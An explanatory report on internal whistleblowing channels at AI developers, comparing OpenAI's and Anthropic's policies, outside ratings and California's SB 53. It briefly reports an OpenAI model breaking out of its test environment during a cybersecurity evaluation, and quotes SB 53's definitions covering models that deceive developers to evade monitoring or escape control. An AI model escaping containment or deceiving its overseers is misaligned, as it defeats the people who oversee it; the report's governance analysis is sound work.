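# Confidential internal channels for reporting safety concerns at AI developers

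## What is a confidential internal reporting channel?

A confidential internal reporting channel lets people who work for an organisation tell it about a problem without their names becoming generally known. At an AI developer, the problem may be a workplace matter such as fraud or harassment, or it may concern the AI models themselves. OpenAI, for example, has an Integrity Line that takes spoken and written reports, including anonymous ones. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), staff can also go to a manager, the compliance team, human resources or the legal department.

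In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer discovers that colleagues have been using a new model inside the company for two weeks, with access to internal code, without the safety test that company rules require before such use. Her manager had waived the test to save time. She tells the compliance office. She is the reporter, and her manager is called the accused whether or not anyone later upholds her complaint. The compliance officer who takes her report is the recipient. If the complaint looks credible, the recipient passes it to an investigator, who reads the test logs and interviews the people involved. The board of directors has authority over all of them and can overrule or dismiss executives, but it can act only on what somebody tells it.

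Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before their first release, under procedures that Microsoft dates to 2021. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker.

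### Names and records

A confidential report comes from someone whose name the recipient knows and discloses only to people who need it. In the engineer's case, the investigator can ask her which log she saw and when, and the company can watch whether her manager starts to sideline her. With an anonymous report, even the recipient does not know who wrote it. That protects the engineer from a careless or hostile recipient, but it also makes it harder to judge how she came to know what she claims, and nobody can protect her from retaliation without knowing who she is. The Integrity Line reduces these drawbacks somewhat, since OpenAI's compliance staff can send questions through it and the reporter can answer without giving a name. OpenAI still warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Anonymity also offers less protection in small teams, since the manager can guess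 who made the report if only four people knew about the missing test.

A formal report is one that the organisation's rules require it to log and follow up, whether or not the reporter gives a name. An informal process handles the concern through a conversation, advice or a quiet settlement, and nobody has a duty to log or investigate it. Suppose the engineer mentions the missing test to the manager's boss over lunch, the boss speaks to the manager, and the team runs the test the next morning. Nobody's career suffers, but the company has no record that the manager waived a required test. If he does it again a year later in another team, a compliance officer who looks him up will find nothing. If the first waiver had been logged with a date, an allegation and an outcome, she could compare the two, and the board could count how often this happens.

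Whether a report is formal doesn't depend on how well the people involved know each other, so even an anonymous message can be a formal report. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns informally first, telling them that these are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels" because judging them takes a lot of context. That is reasonable for technical questions, but it probably also means that many concerns begin, and some end, without being recorded.

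### Misconduct and AI safety concerns

OpenAI defines misconduct, in essence, as conduct that violates the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. It defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Reporting misconduct means accusing someone, but a person can raise a safety concern without doing so. For example, a researcher might think that a new model has become better at finding software flaws than the safeguards allow for.

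The engineer's report could count as either a safety concern or a report of misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the rulebook under which it tests models for severe risks, among its examples of safety concerns. It lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The category matters because OpenAI says the review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance staff track the concern, so it is a formal report, but they aim to find out whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information, rather than whether somebody broke a rule.

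OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The two commitments are in tension because whoever sorts the engineer's report must judge at the outset whether the manager meant to break the rule, which usually takes an investigation to find out.

OpenAI employees and a company representative gave different accounts of how the company tested GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the US senator Chuck Grassley cited Washington Post reporting in which employees said that the company had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols to meet the launch date (Grassley, 2024). An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal agreed that time was tight, but said that he and the company's leaders had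 planned to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. Somebody may have broken a rule if the employees' account is right, whereas the representative described a management judgement about risk, which a person could still object to without accusing anyone.

### Three things called confidentiality

People who run reporting channels use "confidentiality" to refer to protecting the reporter's identity, the accused's identity, and the company's secrets. OpenAI promises to share any information in a report, "including the names of those involved", only with people who need to know, which covers both identities. The company's secrets include test results, launch plans and the models themselves, and OpenAI protects them through the agreements its staff sign. In the statement that accompanied its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes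 raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

These protections can conflict. To be fair to the manager, the company must tell him enough about the allegation for him to answer it, but a detail such as the date of a call with two other people on it may reveal who complained. If the company protects the manager's name by disclosing neither the complaint nor its outcome, the engineer cannot tell whether anyone acted, and a colleague who saw an earlier waiver has no reason to think the waiver matters.

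To convince an outside lawyer that the danger is real, the engineer would have to describe test results that her employer regards as secret. OpenAI tells staff that they may always go to the authorities without notifying the company. But it also lists media leaks, removing documents and unauthorised use of other communication channels as misconduct, and it invites staff to report these through the same Integrity Line. A channel of this kind therefore receives complaints about people like the engineer as well as from them.

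One person can end up in both roles. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The article is not neutral, since Koch founded a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, but it is right that outsiders have almost no way to tell whether an employee who complained was disciplined for complaining or for something else.

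### What a repeat offender could be

A repeat offender is a person responsible for several separate incidents of misconduct. At an AI developer, this could be someone who harasses colleagues, but it could equally be a manager who breaks the rules by waiving required tests on one model after another, or an executive who repeatedly gives the board false information. Each waiver may come with a plausible reason, and each false statement may pass for a misunderstanding, so only someone who can compare the incidents will see the pattern.

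Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how this might look at the top of a company. In a recording played in court in May 2026, OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, spoke of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Futurism reports that Murati told lawyers Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023, as Fortune (2026) notes. He soon returned, and they lost their seats.

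The allegation is testimony rather than a finding, and Musk owns a competing AI company. It is still a useful example. If an executive tells two people opposite things, each hears only one statement, and neither has anything to report until they compare what they were told.

### Why the inside route matters

Staff can see some dangers before anyone outside the company can. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* makes this point about models that a developer uses internally before release, when the public and regulators may not know that they exist. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the risk and told a government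 body.

Many of these dangers break no law, which is part of the difficulty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, while many whistleblower protections cover only violations of the law. California has since passed a law that narrows this gap for catastrophic risks. Elsewhere, the engineer's manager may have broken only a company rule, and perhaps nobody outside the company has the authority to enforce it.

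Secrecy agreements further limit employees' options for reporting concerns outside the company, even to someone the company has invited in. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers what happens when an AI developer asks an external reviewer to check whether it follows its safety rules. Employees may hold back because they fear breaching their confidentiality agreements, or because everyone at the company benefits from a launch or a higher valuation. The paper's proposed remedies include anonymous reporting systems.

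Internal channels also matter because people tend to try them first. A journalist who worked on the Snowden documents writes in the Transformer article that whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the press. This is one reporter's experience, and it leaves out people whose employers listened, since they had no reason to call a journalist. The same article reports that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. An internal channel eases that fear because it keeps the secrets inside the company. Critics of the companies object that it also keeps the concern inside, with the people who may be failing to deal with it.

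### From exit agreements to a published policy

That objection became pressing in May 2024, the month after OpenAI opened the Integrity Line. On 17 May, the news site Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred them for life from criticising the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

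Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents that, Gizmodo reported, had the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. On 23 May OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides, and confirmed that it would not cancel their equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also included an apology from the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

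On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Time, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise such risks openly, and not to punish people who go public after other processes have failed. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff could reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that, once an adequate process existed, staff should use it before going public.

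OpenAI responded that it welcomed rigorous debate. The Decoder noted that the company already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. The signatories had asked for more than a hotline because they also wanted a way to report concerns outside the company.

In July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In his letter of 1 August, Grassley asked, among other things, how many employees since 2023 had asked OpenAI for permission to speak to federal authorities. A company spokesperson answered that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency, and that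 the company had voided the bans on criticism in May, according to the Press Herald (2024). Other members of Congress asked specifically about the Integrity Line, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

In its three-page policy, published that October, OpenAI (2024) confirmed that staff could report anonymously and forbade them to try to identify anyone who had done so. This only partly met the letter's request. The signatories had wanted anonymity that a reporter could verify, but reporters had to trust others to follow the rule, and the policy set up no independent body of experts. If nobody alleged misconduct, OpenAI referred concerns about launches or research plans to the teams responsible for those subjects, so the people who had made a decision could be the ones who received doubts about it.

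Still, no other leading AI developer had published such a policy at that point. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, reported in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that by late January 2026 Anthropic had published a narrower policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

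## What happens to a report inside an AI developer?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published enough for an outsider to trace how a report is meant to proceed, from the first message to the final reply. The engineer whose manager waived a required safety test would have a different experience at each company. At OpenAI, much would depend on whether the company treated her report as being about misconduct or AI safety. At Anthropic, it would depend on whether the missing test breached one particular document, and on whether she had made a report or only asked a question.

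### Raising the concern at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff who suspect misconduct can report it to whichever recipient they are most comfortable with. They can go to managers, Compliance, human resources, the legal department, the Integrity Line, the company's security investigators or, in some countries, a grievance committee. Anyone who receives a concern they cannot resolve should pass it to someone who can. OpenAI also expects managers to escalate issues promptly.

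So if the engineer mentions the missing test to her manager's boss over lunch, he ought to take it further. But if he decides in good faith that running the test the next morning has resolved the problem, nothing in the policy would bring the matter to Compliance.

OpenAI asks contractors to report concerns to their own employer first, except in an emergency or when the concern involves OpenAI employees. A contractor who saw the manager waive the test could report directly to OpenAI because the manager works there. OpenAI prefers to discuss AI safety concerns informally, but staff can escalate them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

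OpenAI's Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, tracks each concern, brings in colleagues who know the subject and tells the reporter about the outcome "to the extent appropriate". Compliance's role is one of the bigger changes since 2024. Transformer had criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to represent the company in a dispute with the reporter. The legal department is still one of the recipients of reports, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) finds it unclear how independent Compliance is from that department.

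### If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct

Suppose the engineer writes that her manager knew the rule and waived the test anyway. She is alleging an intentional violation of policy, so her report should follow the misconduct track. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within 2 business days, then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case. If the allegation is credible, one of the company's investigation teams, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, leads the case. OpenAI may also notify its Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

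The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. He discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" so that they can agree on the outcome and any discipline. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the engineer should receive an update within 30 days of her report. OpenAI also promises to tell her when it has resolved the issue.

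The 30-day deadline only requires OpenAI to update the person who made the report. The company sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, which is understandable for complicated cases, but it means a difficult one can stay open for a long time without breaching the policy.

OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation. It does this only for certain types of concern, and its examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces. A skipped safety test isn't among them, so the engineer may have to raise any retaliation herself. The check also comes rather early, since a manager who wants to punish her may wait for the next performance review.

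OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it can open investigations without management's approval, including investigations of senior managers, and can hire outside experts. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades AI companies about twice a year. But at the end of a case, the investigator still has to agree on the outcome with a manager, who in the engineer's case might be the executive who wanted the model in use quickly. The policy requires a check for conflicts of interest when OpenAI assigns the case, but not when the investigator and the manager settle the outcome.

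### If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern

The engineer might instead write that a new model has access to internal code without having passed the required test, and that she worries about what it could do. Compliance would then probably treat her report as an AI safety concern. It would work with experts on the subject to check that the right people had enough information when they decided.

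After this review, Compliance can either conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with the matter as a business or policy decision, or escalate the concern to senior leaders, the board's Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override its advice. The engineer will hear when the review is over, but OpenAI warns that she may not be fully satisfied with the result, since people can disagree about safety in good faith.

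OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation, so nobody has to interview the engineer's manager or establish who waived the test, as they would on the misconduct track. Nor does anyone have to decide whether the manager broke a rule, so no discipline can follow from the review itself. Unlike on the misconduct track, OpenAI sets no 30-day deadline for an update and mentions no later check for retaliation, although it forbids retaliation in both kinds of case.

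Compliance might learn, for example, that the head of research has since looked at the model and accepted the risk. That would properly answer the question OpenAI asks in these reviews. But the company's log would then record a concern about a model and no allegation against the manager, so the log would be little help if he did it again.

A separate track makes sense because many safety concerns are disagreements about uncertain risks between people who have followed every rule. If OpenAI opened an investigation each time, researchers would have to accuse a colleague to question a decision, and many would probably keep quiet. AIWI counted the new category as an improvement because the 2024 policy had left it unclear what staff could report and what would trigger an independent investigation.

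Reports that contain both a safety concern and an allegation are difficult to sort. OpenAI does not explain how Compliance should do it, or whether a safety review becomes a misconduct case if reviewers find a deliberate breach. The engineer could reduce the problem by stating separately that colleagues are using an untested model and that a named manager knowingly waived the test on a given date. But few people study the reporting policy before they need it, so she may not know that the distinction matters.

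### Raising the concern at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the engineer would first have to find the right channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three for AI safety: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Other breaches of law or company rules fall under a broader internal whistleblowing policy, which Anthropic has not published.

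Whether a missing test counts as a breach depends on what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at the time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. An engineer who reports in August that her team skipped a test in March may need to look up an older version. Anthropic keeps the earlier versions online with a log of the changes.

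The same log contains an example of a breach. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, according to Anthropic (2026). It had found these lapses in its own review and judged that they posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. Readers could see the longer interval as a sensible correction or as the loosening of a rule the company had just broken. Outsiders could discuss the matter only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

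Under Anthropic's current reporting policy, which dates from February 2026, the engineer can report by email or through a hotline. Her report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also names alternative recipients. The board receives updates every quarter, the minimum California law requires, which gives directors a chance to notice similarities between cases. Anthropic may also notify the public of a breach. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention regular board updates. OpenAI decides case by case whether to notify the Audit Committee of a serious allegation or to escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee.

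OpenAI's policy is stronger than Anthropic's on deadlines. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months, and gave Anthropic no points for either.

### A question is not a report

The February version also introduced a way for Anthropic's staff to ask informally about a possible breach. Someone who doesn't know whether the rules required a particular test can find out without accusing anybody. But Anthropic does not count an informal conversation as a report or open an investigation because of one.

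The engineer might ask a colleague in compliance whether the model should have had the test before internal use, and he says that it should have. She may well think she has reported the breach, while he thinks he has just answered a question. As a result, nobody investigates the waiver, and the company doesn't record an incident.

Anthropic explicitly distinguishes informal discussion from a report, so a careful reader can tell which one she is engaged in. OpenAI relies on informal discussion just as much but never states when a conversation about a safety concern becomes something Compliance has to track. At either company, the person who answers could settle the question by asking, "Do you want to make this a report?" and noting the reply.

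### What Anthropic changed after December 2025

Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's platform, and their reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Complaints about Kaplan went to Anthropic's president. This is better than letting the accused handle his own case, but it still keeps the matter among senior colleagues.

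Anthropic also promised to check compliance with the policy through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to promise this publicly, though the company did not explain what it would measure. AIWI could not tell how far the policy covered research partners or how it fit with the company's unpublished rules on other misconduct.

The revision that Anthropic released to its staff in February 2026 added reporting channels and the informal route, and updated the text to match the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision became public on 24 March.

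### How an anonymous conversation works

Anonymous reports used to come by letter or phone, and the recipient had no way to reply. On a modern platform such as the one Anthropic uses, the engineer opens a public web page, describes what happened, attaches documents if she wishes and receives a random password. The platform passes her report to the recipient. If the investigator wants to know which test log she saw, he types the question into the case file. She logs in with her password a few days later and answers it, without giving her name or an address. Because the page is public, she can use her own phone and can still log in after she leaves the company.

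OpenAI similarly tells staff that it cannot access the metadata of an anonymous report, meaning the technical traces that could show who sent it. It also says that investigators who want to meet the reporter must ask through the Integrity Line, and that the reporter can refuse.

The protection has limits even when the technology works. A case may stall if the engineer loses her password or becomes too afraid to return to the conversation. A promise about the platform's metadata doesn't cover the work laptop she might use to reach it. At Anthropic, the guarantee of anonymity applies only inside the reporting tool. If she writes to the Responsible Scaling Officer from an email account without her name on it, she has to rely on his discretion.

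Even an anonymous report may identify its author through its contents. She might attach a log that only five people can open, and the company's access records may show which of them downloaded it that week. Or she may have already made the same argument in a meeting. This is more likely at a company that asks staff to discuss safety concerns openly first, because several people will have heard her make the argument before the report arrives.

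An investigator can reduce these risks by asking for every test record from the past quarter instead of the one log the engineer mentioned, and by paraphrasing her report when questioning the manager. That takes longer and may make the evidence less precise.

OpenAI's written protection against this kind of exposure varies by country. In the European Union, it promises not to disclose a reporter's identity, or information that would let someone deduce it, to anyone except authorised staff without her consent, unless the law requires disclosure. In the United Arab Emirates, it promises to keep a reporter's identity confidential and, where possible and lawful, to notify her before disclosing it to the authorities. In South Korea, it may have to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment, but it promises to keep that information confidential. OpenAI lists no extra terms for the United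 States, so staff there rely on its general promise to share information only with people who need to know. When it revised the policy, OpenAI also dropped the 2024 sentence against trying to identify anonymous reporters. It may still follow the rule in practice, and the ban on retaliation would cover some of the same conduct, but restoring the sentence would have no drawback.

### What other developers have made public

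Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels for employees and its extended workforce, and forbids retaliation against them. In answers to a Future of Life Institute survey in late 2025, the company said that reporters get an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. These deadlines are firmer than those OpenAI has published. If the company misses them, the reporter may escalate internally and to regulators. The terms are good as described, but only staff can compare them with the internal policy.

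Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff and summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a separate procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and every report will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. On that description, the Chief AI Officer would receive complaints about their own decisions. Meta could fix this before finishing the procedure by adding an exception for reports about any of the recipients.

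xAI has published no policy either. According to its answers in late 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published, its policy explicitly covers violations of law, but not breaches of the company's own safety framework or safety concerns that break no rule. The engineer's complaint about a skipped test would therefore fall outside it unless the test was a legal requirement. Staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. xAI accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the people who made them, and it set no deadlines. The company did not answer the 2026 survey.

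The index does not grade Microsoft, but the Future of Life Institute cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its internal reporting system. The passage refers to annual whistleblowing statistics, so the example weakens the argument that such figures are too sensitive for a technology company to release. It does not show how Microsoft would handle a concern about an AI model.

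Even less information is available about the other companies in the index. The institute found no published policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics refers to whistleblower procedures and directs staff to a compliance officer. The French developer Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies, and the campaign has more than 35 signatories. One company, which The Information does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

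### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, which it groups under reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, governance of the system and AI-specific provisions. It draws on international guidelines, including the standard ISO 37002 and the European Union's whistleblower directive, and uses public documents and the companies' answers to its survey. It gives 0 where it has no information.

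| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored ISO 37002 itself at 8.35. All five companies scored well below that, but the trend at four of them looks encouraging.

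I would not read much into the ranking at the top, though.

Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.7 between the winter and the following summer, although the company told the institute that nothing had changed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores differ by only 0.3.

Some scores are hard to explain. In winter, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 points each for two-way anonymous reporting. In summer it gave all three 0 without stating a reason, even though OpenAI's policy describes such a system. The published averages match an equal weighting of the five groups, under which restoring OpenAI's 10 points would raise its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's.

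Scoring missing information as 0 also rewards companies for answering the survey. Meta did not take part in the winter round but did in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Its result for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8 while it was still developing its procedure for AI risks. The institute's approach is defensible, since a protection that staff cannot find does little for them, but a 0 may mean either that a company lacks a safeguard or that it has not mentioned it.

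This matters most for the governance of the system, where every company scored 0 on every item, except that Meta got full marks for its training programme. The institute found no published figures on effectiveness, no rules on how long companies keep reports, no documented case-management system with an audit trail and no independent certification. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these developers could find an old complaint about a manager when a new one arrives.

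AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the European directive and the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, and made 13 recommendations. Outside specialists contributed, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convenes the group responsible for ISO 37002. AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy, published in January 2026, at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical.

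AIWI called this review preliminary. The review counts partial and substantial improvements together, and it is based on the policy's text, so it cannot show how OpenAI treats actual reports. AIWI's advice may not have caused the changes, because OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the advice. AIWI also campaigns on this subject, although it discussed its findings with OpenAI and credited the company for improvements to the policy.

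AIWI listed several remaining gaps, including the lack of an appeal process, a published measure of how well the system works, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The two assessments conflict on the last point, because the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate executive route. This is probably because OpenAI said in the institute's survey that staff can report to a board member or board committee, whereas its policy, which an engineer would consult before complaining about an executive, does not list the board as a recipient.

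### Who should receive the report

The institute also rated how independent the person or team receiving reports is at each company, with a direct connection to the board as the ideal. Google received 8 points, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 3 each. These scores have the weaknesses already described, but the concern about independence is sound, because compliance staff and a Responsible Scaling Officer work for the same management that decides when to launch a model.

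One alternative is an internal audit function, whose staff check whether a company's controls work and normally report to the board or its audit committee instead of to the executives they examine. If the engineer reported to the auditors, they could treat the waived test as a failed control and look for the same failure in other teams. They could do this whether the company classed her report as misconduct or as a safety concern, which would avoid the sorting problem at OpenAI.

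Internal auditors have weaknesses too. Executives may influence their budgets and careers, and many auditors would struggle to judge whether a test of a model's hacking abilities was adequate. If they investigated complaints, they could no longer give the board an independent view of how well the company handles them. A more modest arrangement would leave investigations to Compliance and send internal audit a copy of every report, including those Compliance decides not to investigate.

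## What does the law require of these channels?

Most of the procedures described so far are promises the companies could withdraw. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, turned some of them into legal duties in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic risk. Illinois will impose nearly the same duty from January 2027, while New York's new AI law does not address such channels. The European Union requires a channel at every private company with 50 or more workers, in any industry. US federal law requires one mainly for complaints about accounting at listed companies.

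### Which companies and staff California covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must tell the relevant staff about their rights and must not retaliate against them, but only the large ones must provide an anonymous channel.

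In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI the only other known frontier developer, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. That count is probably out of date because newer models tend to use more computing power.

The law reserves its channel for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that leads to injury or property damage, and loss of control over a model that results in injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

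LawAI finds it unclear how many people this definition includes. A broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights could cause a loss of property. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or even just the part of it that handles catastrophic risks. The engineer who discovered the skipped test might qualify if her job includes checking models before use, but probably not if she only uses them to write software. Courts may eventually settle the question, but until then employees may have to decide whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

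Contractors have no protection under SB 53, even though AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really employees. Relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

### What staff can report

A covered employee can report that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

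SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
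- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

This test is hard to meet, particularly for new technology whose effects nobody can calculate well. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths might not either if they came from separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a person would also fall outside the definition, however large it was.

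The engineer would find it much easier to report a violation of the transparency rules. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. If the published framework requires the test that her manager waived, the waiver probably violates state law, and she doesn't have to estimate how many people the model could kill. If the requirement appears only in an internal manual, she would have to show a danger on the scale described above.

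An employee may be protected even if she is not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is disclosing a violation of law. She can disclose it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

One drawback is that the company decides what goes into its framework beyond the required topics. A company that makes fewer specific commitments gives its staff fewer violations to report. It can also remove a commitment later, although it must publish any material change and explain it within 30 days.

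### What the channel must provide

SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously, but it doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI worries that staff would hesitate to use a channel run by the company's own lawyers, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only covered employees can use the channel, each of them is easier to identify.

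The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. An anonymous reporter can receive these updates only through a two-way channel, so a simple voicemail line would probably not comply. The updates must continue until the investigation ends, whereas OpenAI's published policy sets a deadline only for the first update.

SB 53 requires the company to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors can connect reports about the same manager only if the reports identify that manager. The law doesn't require the company to keep old reports in searchable form, and a new director may never see them.

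The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. If the engineer accuses the head of research, and he is an officer, the other officers and directors must still receive her report, so he cannot use his position to keep it from the board.

The exception removes the duty to show the report to an accused officer or director, but it doesn't forbid anyone from showing it to him, and his closest colleagues will have a copy. The engineer's own manager is probably neither an officer nor a director, in which case he wouldn't receive the quarterly reports anyway. But the clause doesn't prevent an officer from forwarding hers to him. A company could do better by keeping the accused, and anyone who reports to him, out of the handling of the case.

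### A report that staff may file but the law does not protect

A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith, meaning sincerely, that her information shows a danger or a violation. To be protected from retaliation, she must have "reasonable cause" to believe it, which also depends on whether the facts she knew would support the belief.

Suppose a tester on the safety team, who is a covered employee, hears from a colleague that a new model produced working instructions for a biological weapon and that somebody left the result out of the safety report. Neither has seen the result, but the tester believes the story and reports it through the anonymous channel. Because he acted in good faith, the company must accept his report, update him every month and share it with its officers and directors.

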